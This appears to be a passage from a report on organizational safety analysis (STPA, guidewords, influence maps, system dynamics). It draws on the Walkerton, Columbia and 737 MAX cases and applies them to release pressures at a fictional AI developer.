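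After the firings, the three researchers wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. thezvi noted that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly. They may have been afraid, agreed with the company, or thought it improper to comment.

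Counting internal safety reports before and after the firings would help test the claim of a chilling effect, but the result would be hard to interpret because fewer reports could also mean fewer problems. At the 2024 workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents.

An STPA analyst can learn from OpenAI's firing of the researchers without knowing the reason for it. Reason quotes two aviation safety specialists who warn that disciplining even one person over a report could undermine trust and stop useful reports. Even a justified dismissal can silence colleagues if it looks to them like retaliation. For Ostrel, the entry would be "The chief executive dismisses an employee known for raising concerns when colleagues cannot tell whether the concerns were the reason [H-1]."

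The constraint requires someone independent of the chief executive to review the dismissal of any employee who has raised concerns, and to tell staff whether the concerns played any part. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That policy is reasonable, but it would make it hard for colleagues to judge for themselves. A reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only the conclusion.

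## Guidewords and influence maps added to STPA

The four steps of STPA don't include looking for rivals, investors or bonuses. Two doctoral students in Leveson's group at MIT tried to fix this in their theses while keeping the control structure. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, added guidewords, short prompts that each make the analyst consider one kind of cause. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, kept most of her guidewords and added maps of the written policies that bear on a decision.

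### Nine guidewords from accident reports

Stringfellow began with a classification of errors, based on control theory, that included putting goals in the wrong order. She found it useful for sorting the causes of past accidents but of limited use for an organization that had not yet had one. An analyst can use it to see that a manager might put the wrong goal first, but not to find out what would make the manager do so.

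She therefore studied accident reports and analyses from aviation, energy, manufacturing and medicine. For each accident she drew the control structure, identified each controller's responsibilities, and marked every inadequate control action. She then looked for anything in the surroundings that had explained, permitted or encouraged those actions, highlighted the key words, and grouped them into categories. She stopped when no new categories appeared, which social scientists call theoretical saturation. She checked the resulting guidewords by applying them to further accidents, where she used all of them and needed no others.

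| Guideword | What it covers |
|---|---|
| History | Experience, education, cultural norms, past behaviour |
| Pressures | Time, schedule, production and politics, as well as pay and other incentives |
| Resources | Staff, money, time |
| Safety culture | Values, expectations, incident reporting, workarounds, safety management |
| Tools and interface | Risk assessments, checklists, displays |
| Communication | Language, procedures, data, information that somebody needs |
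| Training | Formal, informal and on-the-job preparation for the work |
| Human cognition | Fit between person and task, tolerance of risk |
| Human physiology | Sleep, intoxication, the limits of the body |

Stringfellow defines "pressures" as any positive or negative forces that can influence a controller or an organization, so Ostrel's release bonus, its next funding round and the rival's launch are all pressures. "Resources" means whether staff, money and time are available, which would cover a testing budget too small for the tests the safety lead orders. She treats "safety culture" as something an organization has and can even engineer by changing its procedures, as the managers do in the dispute Reason describes. Safety culture includes what staff think of incident reporting and whether the organization tolerates workarounds. She expects analysts to need interviews to discover it,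 because a company's vision statement is unlikely to reveal it.

The successful check on further accidents is weaker evidence than it seems. If "pressures" covers any force that can influence anyone, it is hard to imagine an accident that would need a tenth guideword. Stringfellow's categories also depend on what investigators chose to write down, and an influence they seldom ask about would rarely appear even in a large set of reports.

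The guidewords overlap, since a tool can also be a resource, and she doesn't mind which one leads an analyst to a flaw. She also doesn't mind where the analyst places an influence in the model. She writes that the evidence often can't show whether someone acted on a false belief or a bad decision rule, because "we cannot read minds", and that knowing would not explain why the person did it. This is sensible advice for an analyst stuck on a classification, but the difference still matters for choosing a remedy, as it did with the release lead and the faulty filter.

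### The approval of the Predator at Nogales

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, a remotely piloted aircraft on border patrol, crashed within 100 yards of a home in Nogales, Arizona, without injuring anyone. The pilot's console had frozen, so the pilot moved to a second console, which a border agent had been using to operate the camera, but did not follow the checklist for switching. The lever that had adjusted the camera there now controlled the engine, and it was in the position that cuts off the fuel.

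Stringfellow's analysis extends beyond the pilot and the lever to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which had given the customs and border agency a certificate to fly an aircraft that did not meet the normal standards. The FAA waived its airworthiness requirement, let the agency certify the aircraft itself, and allowed flights in areas where the ground station could lose radio contact. It did not require applicants to supply evidence that their aircraft was safe. A control analysis can identify all of this as unsafe control actions and missing feedback, without using guidewords.

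She used the guidewords to find possible reasons. Under "history", the agency had already flown the route several times without an accident, which may have reassured the FAA. Under "pressures", she lists strong political pressure to approve the mission quickly for national security. Under "resources", the FAA had no in-house experts to assess such an aircraft. Under "communication", the secrecy of the missions may have hindered discussion, and nobody had told the FAA about earlier problems with the aircraft, whose consoles had locked up nine times in three months.

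In her entry for "safety culture", she says she thinks that even a strong safety culture at the FAA would not have been enough, because the agency had too little authority over other public agencies. She recommends placing FAA staff with security clearances inside those agencies. This is close to the embedded evaluators that Amodei later proposed for AI developers, except that the FAA staff would have a regulator's backing. She also recommends that nobody waive the airworthiness requirement without a risk assessment. Officials would still face political pressure, but those who gave in to it would have to do so on the record.

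The evidence for these entries varies in strength. Stringfellow states the political pressure as a fact, without citing a witness or document, and she notes that the official accident report contained little about organizational problems. She records pressures, resources, tools, interface and physiology as unknown for the air traffic controllers, who lost track of the aircraft and did not declare an emergency. The next investigator can use these gaps to decide what to ask. She suggests that investigators may have to change their methods, since they don't currently ask people about their process models.

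### Using the guidewords before an accident

Stringfellow also turned the guidewords into a hazard analysis method called SHOW (STAMP extension for Humans and Organizations using guideWords). Its early stages resemble STPA, but she advises analysts to include in the control structure anyone who can influence the people setting the system's requirements, anyone who can affect the developers' resources, and anyone an accident would harm. Her examples include lobbyists and unions. Ostrel's investors clearly qualify, and the rival arguably does too, though the handbook's advice on the system boundary might exclude both.

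Once the analyst has listed the unsafe control actions, the guidewords come in. A person in control of something needs suitable goals, a suitable control algorithm, an accurate model of the process, an accurate model of the organization, and coordination with other decision-makers. Combining these five needs with the nine guidewords gives a grid of 45 cells, and Stringfellow supplies an example for each. To combine "pressures" with goals, for instance, the analyst:

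1. identifies the pressures on the controller;
2. works out how they could change over time;
3. checks whether they could make the controller put goals in an unsafe order, and changes the design if they could.

The second of these tasks would be easy to skip. Stringfellow points out that some incentives become harmful only when the system is performing badly, so a bonus that looked harmless when the board approved it may need to be reviewed again after a poor quarter.

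Her longest example is an outpatient surgery unit. Surgeons must screen patients for risk and wait for an anaesthetist if the risk is high. The unsafe control action is to skip the screening or ignore its result. Under "pressures", she found that a nurse manager ranks surgeons every week by how fully they use their operating time and whether they finish their cases. The most productive surgeons get better time slots and the nurses they prefer. The wait for an anaesthetist can be long, and the screening tool rates many patients as high-risk when the surgeons consider them low-risk. Surgeons may never learn of a complication, because another doctor or hospital may treat it.

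This explains why competent surgeons who care about safety would skip a safety check. Stringfellow proposes taking away surgeons' power to waive the screening and building a better tool. She would also reward the surgeons with the fewest adverse events, after adjusting for their patients' risk. This reward has a weakness similar to that of Medicare's readmission penalty, because a surgeon could also improve the figure by reporting fewer events.

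The method also covers outside bodies, and she advises analysts to read the contracts with them. In her example, Continental Airlines paid a commuter airline only for the flights it completed, which gave the commuter airline a strong financial reason not to cancel. An analyst at Ostrel would read the investment agreement to see what financial incentives it creates.

These examples show that an analyst can use the method, but Stringfellow does not measure how much more it finds than STPA alone. She does compare it with Human HAZOP, an older technique whose guidewords, such as "no action" and "more time", help a team list the ways a task could go wrong. A team that used Human HAZOP on a new air traffic technology identified poor training as a cause of confusion over call signs, but did not ask whether the training had enough funding. Stringfellow argues that her guidewords would lead an analyst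 to ask. She doesn't know which technique gives more consistent results, and accepts that she can't prove hers is complete. She also expects her method to take more time than others, and doubts that engineers could use it successfully without support from managers, some of whom may not see themselves as part of the problem.

### Influences as controls from outside the diagram

Montes, an Air Force major, wanted to make testing new aircraft safer. Hazard analysts in aviation may model a single phase of work, such as a flight, with the pilot or an air traffic controller at the top of the diagram. The diagram then leaves out the people who trained the pilot and wrote the flight rules, although they still affect what the pilot does.

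He calls such effects influences. In his account, an influence is a control or communication that would appear as an ordinary arrow if the analyst drew the whole organization. It usually develops over a longer period than the phase under study. For example, two aircraft avoid each other partly because of right-of-way rules written long before either took off. Whether something is an influence or a control action therefore depends largely on where the analyst drew the boundary and how quickly the effect changes. If the analyst extends the diagram to include the flying school, pilot training becomes a control action.

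This definition suits Ostrel's bonus terms, which the board set months before the release. The norm against raising doubts fits less well, because nobody in even the largest diagram issues it. Montes allows for such norms by distinguishing explicit influences, which someone has put into formal words, from tacit ones, which people absorb by association. In his example, a company might send assembly-line workers a letter telling them to stop using one feature of a computer display, or the workers might complain about the feature over lunch until they tend to avoid it. The effect is much the same, but an analyst new to the industry would probably find only the letter, so Montes wants experienced practitioners to take part in the analysis.

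He sorts influences into societal culture, organizational culture, standards of behaviour, and rules and techniques. He adds settings carried over from another phase, such as a display that a worker forgot to reset before a handover. He also extends the process model to include motives. For example, a pilot may want to get home early, and may understand well or badly how the organization's main aims translate into the pilot's own objectives.

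Montes introduced the Explicit-Influence Map and drew one for an Air Force test wing. Title 10 of the US Code, the law that governs the armed forces, is at the top. Two Defense Department directives below it shape all the policies on this kind of testing. The next level has policies for the major offices, followed by groups of documents on subjects such as safety, airspace, test ranges and airworthiness. A reader can follow the policies down from the law to the work of front-line testers.

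The entries on the influence map are documents, whereas the boxes in a control structure are controllers. An arrow in a control structure means that one controller can direct another at some moment, so the analyst can ask whether the direction might come too late. A path on the map means that one document shapes those below it. The analyst can find out who wrote each document, who could amend it, and whether it conflicts with another that the same tester has to follow.

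An anecdote from Montes shows the limits of such a map. A safety officer told him about a review of a plan to drop two newly designed fuel tanks from a fighter aircraft. The officer wanted the team to prepare for one tank getting stuck, but the board disregarded him because the contractor's calculations showed that both tanks would almost certainly fall. One tank stuck, and the crew had no procedure for it, though the aircraft landed safely. A policy map could include the rule that required the review, but not that the board trusted the contractor's calculations more than the officer's concern.

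### One release decision at Ostrel

Suppose the rival launches a competing model on a Monday, when Ostrel's safety lead still has three weeks of tests to run. On Wednesday the chief executive orders a release for the following week. The unsafe control action is "The chief executive orders a release when the safety lead has not finished testing the model [H-1]."

*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) teaches a more structured version of the last step than the 2018 handbook does, so it makes a fairer comparison. The analyst separates cases where the controller had correct information from cases where the information was inadequate. For example, if the chief executive knew that the tests were unfinished, the analyst asks why they would still make this decision, and considers responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, the interpretation of information, the controller's internal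 state and any other inputs.

The chief executive answers for revenue as well as safety, and believes that the last weeks of testing rarely find anything. News of the rival's launch is another input, and it made an early release seem reasonable, so plain STPA can identify the rival's influence through a standard prompt. But Thomas's list of common causes consists of parts of the controller and its inputs, and doesn't include pay, investors or culture by name. An analyst could record the news from the rival and never ask why it influenced the chief executive so much.

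Using Stringfellow's guidewords, the analyst would ask about "pressures" and learn of a funding round that closes in five weeks. Asking about "history" would bring up the last two early releases, which caused no trouble, and asking about "resources" would show that the testers could finish in ten days if they had more computers. Under "human cognition", Stringfellow notes that people take greater risks when they face a loss than when they face a gain, and the chief executive has been describing the rival's launch as customers lost. The funding round also suggests a remedy that the news of the launch did not. The company could agree with investors beforehand that finishing the tests will not count against it.

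For an influence map, the analyst collects documents. The safety policy requires eight weeks of testing. The annual plan, which the board approved in January, commits the company to answering any major rival release within two weeks. Both documents influence the same release checklist, and neither specifies which takes priority. The chief executive who cut the tests short was following the annual plan, but an analyst who had only interviewed the chief executive might have attributed the decision to nerves. The board can correct the conflict by amending a sentence.

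| Influence on the release | STPA with Thomas's prompts | Guidewords | Influence map |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of the rival's launch | Yes, as another input | Yes, under "pressures" | No, the rival writes none of Ostrel's documents |
| Funding round | Only if the analyst keeps asking why | Yes, under "pressures" | Only if a written agreement mentions it |
| Two early releases without trouble | Perhaps, behind a belief about testing | Yes, under "history" | No |
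| Annual plan that conflicts with the safety policy | Perhaps, as a conflict of responsibilities | Perhaps, under "communication" | Yes |
| Staff dislike of holding up a launch | Only if the analyst keeps asking why | Yes, under "safety culture", if someone admits it | No |

Ostrel is fictional, so the table can show which questions each method raises but not how often real analysts would find the answers. In this case, the guidewords raise the widest range of questions, and the map helps with the one row where people might honestly not know that two documents conflict.

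### Answers, upkeep and evidence

The phrase "if someone admits it" in the table is an important qualification. A chief executive asked about pressures may reply that there were none and that the decision was purely technical. The analyst then writes "none identified", and an outsider who reads the analysis as part of a safety case sees that somebody considered pressures. A false answer may do more harm in a safety case than a missing question, because the reader can no longer see the gap.

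Stringfellow offers some protection against this. She suggests asking people how they think their superiors and colleagues would rank their goals, because people often describe others' views more accurately than their own. If staff deny that anyone uses workarounds, she would ask how they can be sure. She also advises comparing what people say about their goals with what they do. At Ostrel, the analyst could compare the dates of past releases with those of rivals' launches. If four of the last five releases came within ten days of a rival's, the analyst would have reason to re-examine the chief executive's answer.

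The grid also creates a lot of work. Filling in all 45 cells for Ostrel's board, chief executive, two leads and regulator would mean answering 225 questions, and a tired analyst could answer many of them carelessly. Stringfellow offers the grid's examples as a reference, not as required steps, which reduces the work but leaves the analyst to decide which questions to skip.

An influence map also has to be kept up to date. Montes describes a military handbook that tried to combine testing, airworthiness and operating safety. The regulations it covered changed so much that the Air Force gave up updating it. An AI developer that rewrites its safety framework every few months would probably find an influence map just as hard to maintain, and an outdated map could lead an analyst to think a superseded rule still applied.

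Much of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who developed them. Stringfellow chose the accident reports, derived the guidewords and did the analyses that demonstrate them. Montes applied his extended method to testing in his own service. He also surveyed test professionals about its usefulness, but their opinions cannot establish how many influences it would miss. Thomas reports that his newer version of the last step revealed overlooked causes in every trial over eight years, though many of the trials he lists are MIT theses or projects in which he took part. Montes later adopted Stringfellow's guidewords because he found them worth using, but he worked in the same group.

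A better test would have two teams of analysts study the same company, give guidewords to only one team, and ask former employees which team had found the influences that mattered. The former employees would have to compare the flaws rather than the headings because, as Stringfellow acknowledges, two engineers can reach the same flaw through different guidewords.

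## Gradual weakening of safeguards under pressure

An analyst can use guidewords to work out why Ostrel's chief executive cut the tests short in one week. The control structure behind that analysis describes the company at one moment, but pay, competition and habit often act through many small decisions over several years. *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis* (Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, 2003) calls successive diagrams of a changing control structure "static snapshots". An analyst who compares two of these diagrams can see that a safeguard has gone, but not what removed it.

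### How work moves towards the limit of safety

The standard account of how safeguards gradually weaken under pressure comes from Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). People at work always have some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits. Past one limit the company fails financially, past another the workload becomes unacceptable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push the work away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the limit of safety.

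Safeguards can weaken without anyone intending it. Staff vary their methods from day to day as conditions change, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movements of molecules in a gas. The variations that save money or effort tend to last, so over time the work shifts toward lower cost and less effort.

Backup safeguards can hide this weakening, because breaking one of several defences has no immediate visible effect. At Ostrel, the testers might stop repeating a slow test because another team monitors how customers use the model. The monitoring team might drop its night shift because the testers have already checked the model. Each decision is reasonable if the other team keeps working as before, but neither team knows what the other has done.

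Rasmussen's main example is the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and harbours had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He argues that if one supposed root cause had been absent, something else would very likely have set off the accident later. That is hard to test, and his cases all ended in disaster. Other companies under the same pressures may have moved towards the limit, noticed and pulled back, and courts would have had no reason to report on them.

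Rasmussen considers three remedies. A company can widen the safety margin, but people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. It can run safety campaigns, but these work only for as long as they continue. It can also make the limit itself visible to the people working near it, which is the remedy he prefers. One reason he gives, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, is that managers in a competitive market never stop adapting and optimizing.

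### Nine small cuts at Ostrel

Suppose Ostrel measures how much expert review it can give each model and sets the starting level at 100. The safety lead has worked out that below 70 the reviewers would probably miss dangerous capabilities. Every quarter the chief executive cuts review capacity by 4% to pay for something more urgent.

| Quarter | Review capacity | Change since last quarter | Change since the start |
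|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0 | −4% | −4% |
| 4 | 84.9 | −4% | −15% |
| 6 | 78.3 | −4% | −22% |
| 8 | 72.1 | −4% | −28% |
| 9 | 69.3 | −4% | −31% |

Capacity falls below the floor in the ninth quarter, after the smallest of the nine cuts (2.9 points, compared with 4 points for the first). If each new model needs slightly more review than the last, so that the floor rises by 2% a quarter, capacity falls below it in the sixth quarter instead.

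An STPA analyst could ask several questions about these cuts, with different results.

| Question | What the analyst would learn |
|---|---|
| Is this cut unsafe? | Nothing for eight quarters. The ninth cut is unsafe, if someone has set a floor and measures capacity |
| Has the chief executive kept cutting for too long? | That capacity is wearing away, if the analyst treats the nine cuts as one continuing action |
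| What does the chief executive believe about capacity? | That the belief may be false, if budget reports show only the change since last quarter |
| How could this safeguard weaken over time? | That capacity could wear away, possibly before the first cut |
| Why does the chief executive keep cutting? | What the pressures are, but not whether one cut makes the next more likely |

The question of how safeguards weaken over time comes from *Engineering a Safer World*, where Leveson makes it a final step in STPA. One of her examples is a warning light that shows operators when opening a door is dangerous. Operators may find a way around the light if it slows them down, or someone may move equipment in front of it. She recommends regular audits to check that the assumptions behind the analysis still hold.

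Her advice to evaluate planned changes might not help Ostrel, because a 4% cut hardly seems like a change. Repeating the analysis after every small cut would also be impractical. A better rule would be to repeat it whenever capacity has fallen at least 10% since the last analysis, which would first happen in the third quarter.

### Adding simulation to the control structure

System dynamics is a way of simulating quantities that build up or run down over time. The modeller identifies these quantities, such as trained staff or unfinished repairs, and writes equations for what raises or lowers each one. A computer then calculates how they change together. Jay Forrester created the field at MIT in the 1950s. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) explains how her group combined system dynamics with STPA.

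The models contain reinforcing feedback loops, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction, and balancing loops, in which a change sets off a response that counteracts it. A late response may do little good or overshoot, as when a ship's crew keeps turning the rudder because the ship has not yet begun to turn.

Ostrel's cuts could easily form a reinforcing loop. Each quarter without an accident makes the chief executive more confident that the company can afford another cut. Suppose this confidence makes each cut half a percentage point larger than the last, starting at 4%. Capacity then falls below 70 in the seventh quarter instead of the ninth. A serious incident would presumably end the cuts, creating a balancing loop. But if the first incident is discovered three quarters after capacity falls below the floor, capacity will already be down to 52.

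The painkiller Vioxx is a real example of such a delay. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because of concerns that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In a model by Matthieu Couturier, which Leveson describes, earnings from prescriptions pay for marketing, which leads to more prescriptions. Reports of side effects should have slowed this growth, but doctors had written millions of prescriptions by the time the first severe side effects came to light.

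Leveson's group first uses the control structure to guide what to model, then uses the simulation to explain why that structure changes. The simulation is clearly better for this than the table of unsafe control actions, because the modeller can include "schedule pressure" as a quantity that rises and falls, with causes and effects, without naming a controller who issues it. Ostrel's norm against raising doubts, which had no place in the table, could be modelled as a quantity that lowers the share of faults people report.

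### The water supply at Walkerton

In May 2000, heavy rain carried bacteria from farm manure into a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. More than 2,300 people, roughly half the town, became ill, and seven died. The water utility's general manager had let another well run without chlorination and had hidden test results that showed contamination. At the public inquiry, the provincial government argued that he and the utility were solely responsible.

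Leveson and colleagues instead studied how the safeguards around the utility had weakened over two decades. They first drew the control structure that was meant to keep the water safe, then traced how it changed.

| Period | What changed | What was missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | The environment ministry approved the well despite its known vulnerability | Special conditions for operating it |
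| 1992–94 | The ministry set stricter conditions for new approvals and required continuous monitoring of vulnerable wells | Any programme to apply these rules to existing wells |
| Mid-1990s onwards | The ministry's budget fell by 42%, and it laid off 900 of its 2,400 monitoring, testing, inspection and enforcement staff | Enough inspectors to follow up on problems |
| 1996 | The province closed its water-testing laboratories | A legal duty on private laboratories to report bad results to health officials |
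| 1996–97 | The province dropped *E. coli* tests from its drinking-water surveillance programme, then closed the programme | The ministry's own information on water quality |
| 1998 | Inspectors found *E. coli* and too little chlorine at Walkerton | A follow-up inspection |

When Leveson and colleagues redrew the structure as it stood at the time of the accident, many of the feedback loops had disappeared. For example, while the government ran the laboratories, a guideline was enough to ensure that health officials heard about bad results. The private laboratory that Walkerton used in May 2000 didn't know about the guideline, considered test results confidential, and sent them only to the utility's manager. Leveson and colleagues call this asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes but the parts that depend on it do not.

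Leveson also describes a system dynamics model of the Ontario system, in which political pressure to cut budgets and red tape reduces oversight. Training and inspections then get worse, and the risk of infection rises. Outbreaks should eventually make the public less keen on deregulation, which would restore oversight. But an outbreak may not come for years, and in the meantime ministers can take the lack of outbreaks as evidence that the controls were unnecessary.

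The model explains well why so many safeguards weakened together, but it explains the pressure itself less well because it takes the demands for smaller budgets and less regulation as given. Its variables are also all continuous, which Leveson regards as the most serious limitation of such simulations. Continuous variables represent a shrinking budget better than the closure of the laboratories, which was a single decision. Ordinary STPA could have examined the closure with an entry such as "The province closes its laboratories when no law requires private ones to report contamination".

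Walkerton is also a counterexample to the idea that nobody notices a gradual decline. Ministry officials, the provincial ombudsman and the environmental commissioner all warned the government. In January 2000, ministry staff reported that nothing now ensured that health officials would hear about contaminated water, and the government ignored the report. By contrast, when officials warned in 1997 that the ministry could face lawsuits, the government passed a law that protected it from them. Better feedback might have helped the utility's manager, who didn't understand how dangerous *E. coli* was, but the ministers already had feedback and didn't change their priorities.

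### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

Leveson's group tried to anticipate this kind of decline at NASA. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA created the Independent Technical Authority. The agency's chief engineer took charge of technical standards and waivers from them, and delegated parts of the job to senior engineers called warrant holders. The warrant holders had their own budget and line of management, so that a shuttle manager with a launch date to meet could not overrule them.

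NASA's experts assessed the risks of the new arrangement through interviews and meetings. A group at MIT separately used STPA. They defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident, drew the control structure, and checked who was responsible for each safety requirement. This alone exposed some gaps. For example, engineers were supposed to raise technical concerns through the warrant holders but had no defined way to complain about a warrant holder.

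The analysts then applied the four types of unsafe control action to each responsibility. According to Leveson, they identified about 250 risks, including all of the roughly 100 that NASA had found. They found more partly because they included more organizations, such as Congress and the White House. Leveson acknowledges that NASA's experts may have thought of some of the additional risks and discarded them.

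Some of the 250 risks involved gradual decline, such as outside pressure weakening the technical standards over time or waivers becoming routine. An analyst who thinks of a slow decline can therefore record it in the table of unsafe control actions, but the table does not show how the decline would develop or which of the 250 risks deserves attention first.

*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the simulations that the group used for this. The group divided the shuttle programme into nine smaller models, covering subjects such as launch rates, safety staff, the ageing of the shuttles and the authority itself. They tested each model separately and then connected them. To see how the authority might fare, they ran the whole model 200 times, randomly varying the inputs describing the authority by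 up to 30% in either direction.

In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, but its influence slowly declined after an early peak. Success made safety look like a solved problem, managers moved resources to more urgent work, and the quality of safety analyses fell.

In the other runs, the authority's influence rose quickly and then collapsed. With too few staff or too little support, its engineers could not keep up with the problems they had to investigate. They cut corners, their fixes worked less well, and more problems followed. As the authority lost standing, it influenced decisions less. Accidents eventually brought money back to safety work, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use it well. Its overloaded staff issued large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

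The analysis also found a weakness in the authority's independence. The warrant holders relied on engineers called trusted agents, who worked for both the authority and the shuttle projects, so schedule pressure could still affect the information that reached the warrant holders. Ostrel's safety lead has a similar problem whenever he or she hears about a fault through the release lead.

### How far to trust the equations

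The share of failed runs, about 25%, depends on the 30% range the modellers chose and on equations that contain many of their judgements, so it is not an estimate of the chance that NASA's authority would collapse. In one successful run, a serious incident or accident occurs around month 850. That is about 71 years in, more than twice as long as the shuttles flew, and should not be read as a forecast.

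Quantities such as "schedule pressure" and "perceived risk" have no natural unit, and a modeller may have little data for deciding whether doubling the pressure halves the number of reports or lowers it by a tenth. In the Ostrel example, each quiet quarter made the next cut half a percentage point larger, but no one at Ostrel could say whether that figure is right. Capacity would fall below the floor in the eighth quarter if the figure were a quarter of a point, and in the sixth if it were a full point.

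The tests that Dulac and colleagues describe help only in part. They checked, for instance, that the model allocates a constant level of resources to safety when there is no outside pressure. This is a sensible way to test whether the equations match the modellers' expectations, but it doesn't establish that real managers behave that way. Similarly, the simulations in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduce the movement towards the limit that Rasmussen described, which shows that his account is consistent but not how often companies follow it.

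The modellers reply that they want to understand why safeguards weaken and what to watch, which does not require exact dates. Because the inputs were uncertain, Dulac and colleagues varied them and looked for patterns of behaviour across the runs. About three-quarters of the 250 risks corresponded to something in the model, so they could rank those risks by how strongly they responded to changes elsewhere. They suggested substitutes for quantities they could not measure directly, such as judging the authority's credibility by whether it could still recruit the best engineers. They concede that building such models takes much effort and expertise, and that someone still has to test the suggested warning signs on the real organization.

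This seems a good defence of using the simulations to decide what to monitor, but a much weaker one of using them to decide how many reviewers Ostrel should hire. The modellers could add that a chief executive who approves a 4% cut without equations is also guessing how capacity affects safety, but hasn't written the guess down where a colleague could challenge it.

### Warning signs for Ostrel

In the NASA simulations, some obvious warning signs came too late. The accumulation of waivers became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation responded sooner. Dulac and colleagues point out that this number could also be misleading, because warrant holders might not hear about the problems, and they expect that an organization will need several measures together.

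The handbook's warning signs come from the assumptions recorded during the hazard analysis, so they need no simulation. An assumption-based leading indicator is a sign that one of these assumptions has failed or is weakening. For each indicator, the company decides how and when to check it, and what to do if the result is bad. The company can also act in advance to keep the assumption true or to prepare for its failure.

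For Ostrel, three indicators might look like this, with invented thresholds.

| | Incentives | Competition | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The release lead passes on faults even when a bonus is at stake | A rival's launch does not shorten testing | Testers report faults close to a launch |
| Indicator | The share of serious faults in the testers' records that the release lead has passed to the safety lead | Days of planned testing lost in the two weeks after a rival's announcement | The share of testers who report a harmless fault that the safety lead has planted in a test copy |
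| When to check | Weekly in the last month before a bonus date | After every major announcement by a rival | In the final week of testing for each model |
| Warning level | Below 95% | More than two days | Below 80%, or a fall in two tests running |
| Response | The board suspends the bonus date, and testers report directly to the safety lead | The board must approve the launch date | An outside interviewer asks the testers why, and the launch waits for another review |

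The release lead could defeat the incentives indicator by persuading testers to leave faults out of their records, so someone else should check a sample of the test results directly. The competition indicator would miss a company that plans short tests from the start because it expects a rival to launch. To catch this, Ostrel could compare each new test plan with those from two years earlier. Planting a fault is the most direct way to see whether people speak up, but testers who feel tricked may trust the safety lead less. Ostrel should tell testers that it runs such tests, and should never use the results against an individual.

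Each of the three indicators needs someone who is required to respond to it. Ontario had plenty of warning signs before Walkerton, but no rule required the government to act on them.

The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Suppose Ostrel needs two quarters to hire and train a reviewer. An alarm set at a capacity of 75 would go off in the eighth quarter, one quarter before capacity falls below the floor, so new reviewers would arrive too late. An alarm set at 80 would go off in the sixth quarter, leaving three quarters to hire and train them.

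## What accident investigations find, and whether control analysis finds it too

Accident investigators interview people, read budgets and emails, and record whatever seems to have mattered. They don't usually start from a control structure, so their findings offer an independent check on STPA. For each organizational cause of a real accident, an analyst can ask whether it would have been obvious from the control structure, whether it would have come up only in a loss scenario, or whether the four steps would have missed it.

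### Columbia and the 737 MAX

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The board that investigated the accident thought NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with it as the foam.

NASA had known for two decades that the shuttle's external tank shed foam. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that every attempt to fix the problem had failed. The paper also describes financial pressure on the shuttle programme from agencies such as the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget and pushed NASA to justify its existence. More missions brought in more funding but left less time for maintenance and testing. Before the Columbia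 accident, all shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down to the launch of Node 2, a section of the International Space Station.

The board also found that an informal chain of command had developed outside NASA's rules. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers who suspected damage asked for pictures of the wing. Mission managers cancelled the request, which had not come through the channel they recognized.

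Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, new software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. A 2020 report by the majority staff of a US House committee covered Boeing's business as well as the software. In 2011, Boeing was under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, the A320neo, and decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. One selling point was that existing 737 pilots would need no simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training turned out to be necessary.

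The committee also criticized how the FAA had certified the aircraft. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid them. Boeing did not tell the FAA that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator. Kroll and colleagues report in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the 737 version had important differences that pilots did not hear about.

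| Where an STPA analyst would find the cause | Columbia | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| In the control structure | Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money | Boeing employees certified Boeing's designs for the FAA |
| Only in loss scenarios | The launch date, the belief that foam strikes were harmless, the informal chain of command | The promise of no simulator training, the withheld test result, the fear of losing orders to Airbus |
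| Nowhere | Compromises that won approval for the shuttle in the 1970s, the lack of an agreed national aim for human spaceflight | The rivalry itself, as opposed to Boeing's response to it |

This sorting is a matter of judgement. Delegated certification is in the top row because a control diagram would show arrows from both the FAA and Boeing to a Boeing employee who certified a design for the FAA, and Boeing paid the employee's salary. An analyst who drew those arrows would probably ask which of the two the employee obeyed.

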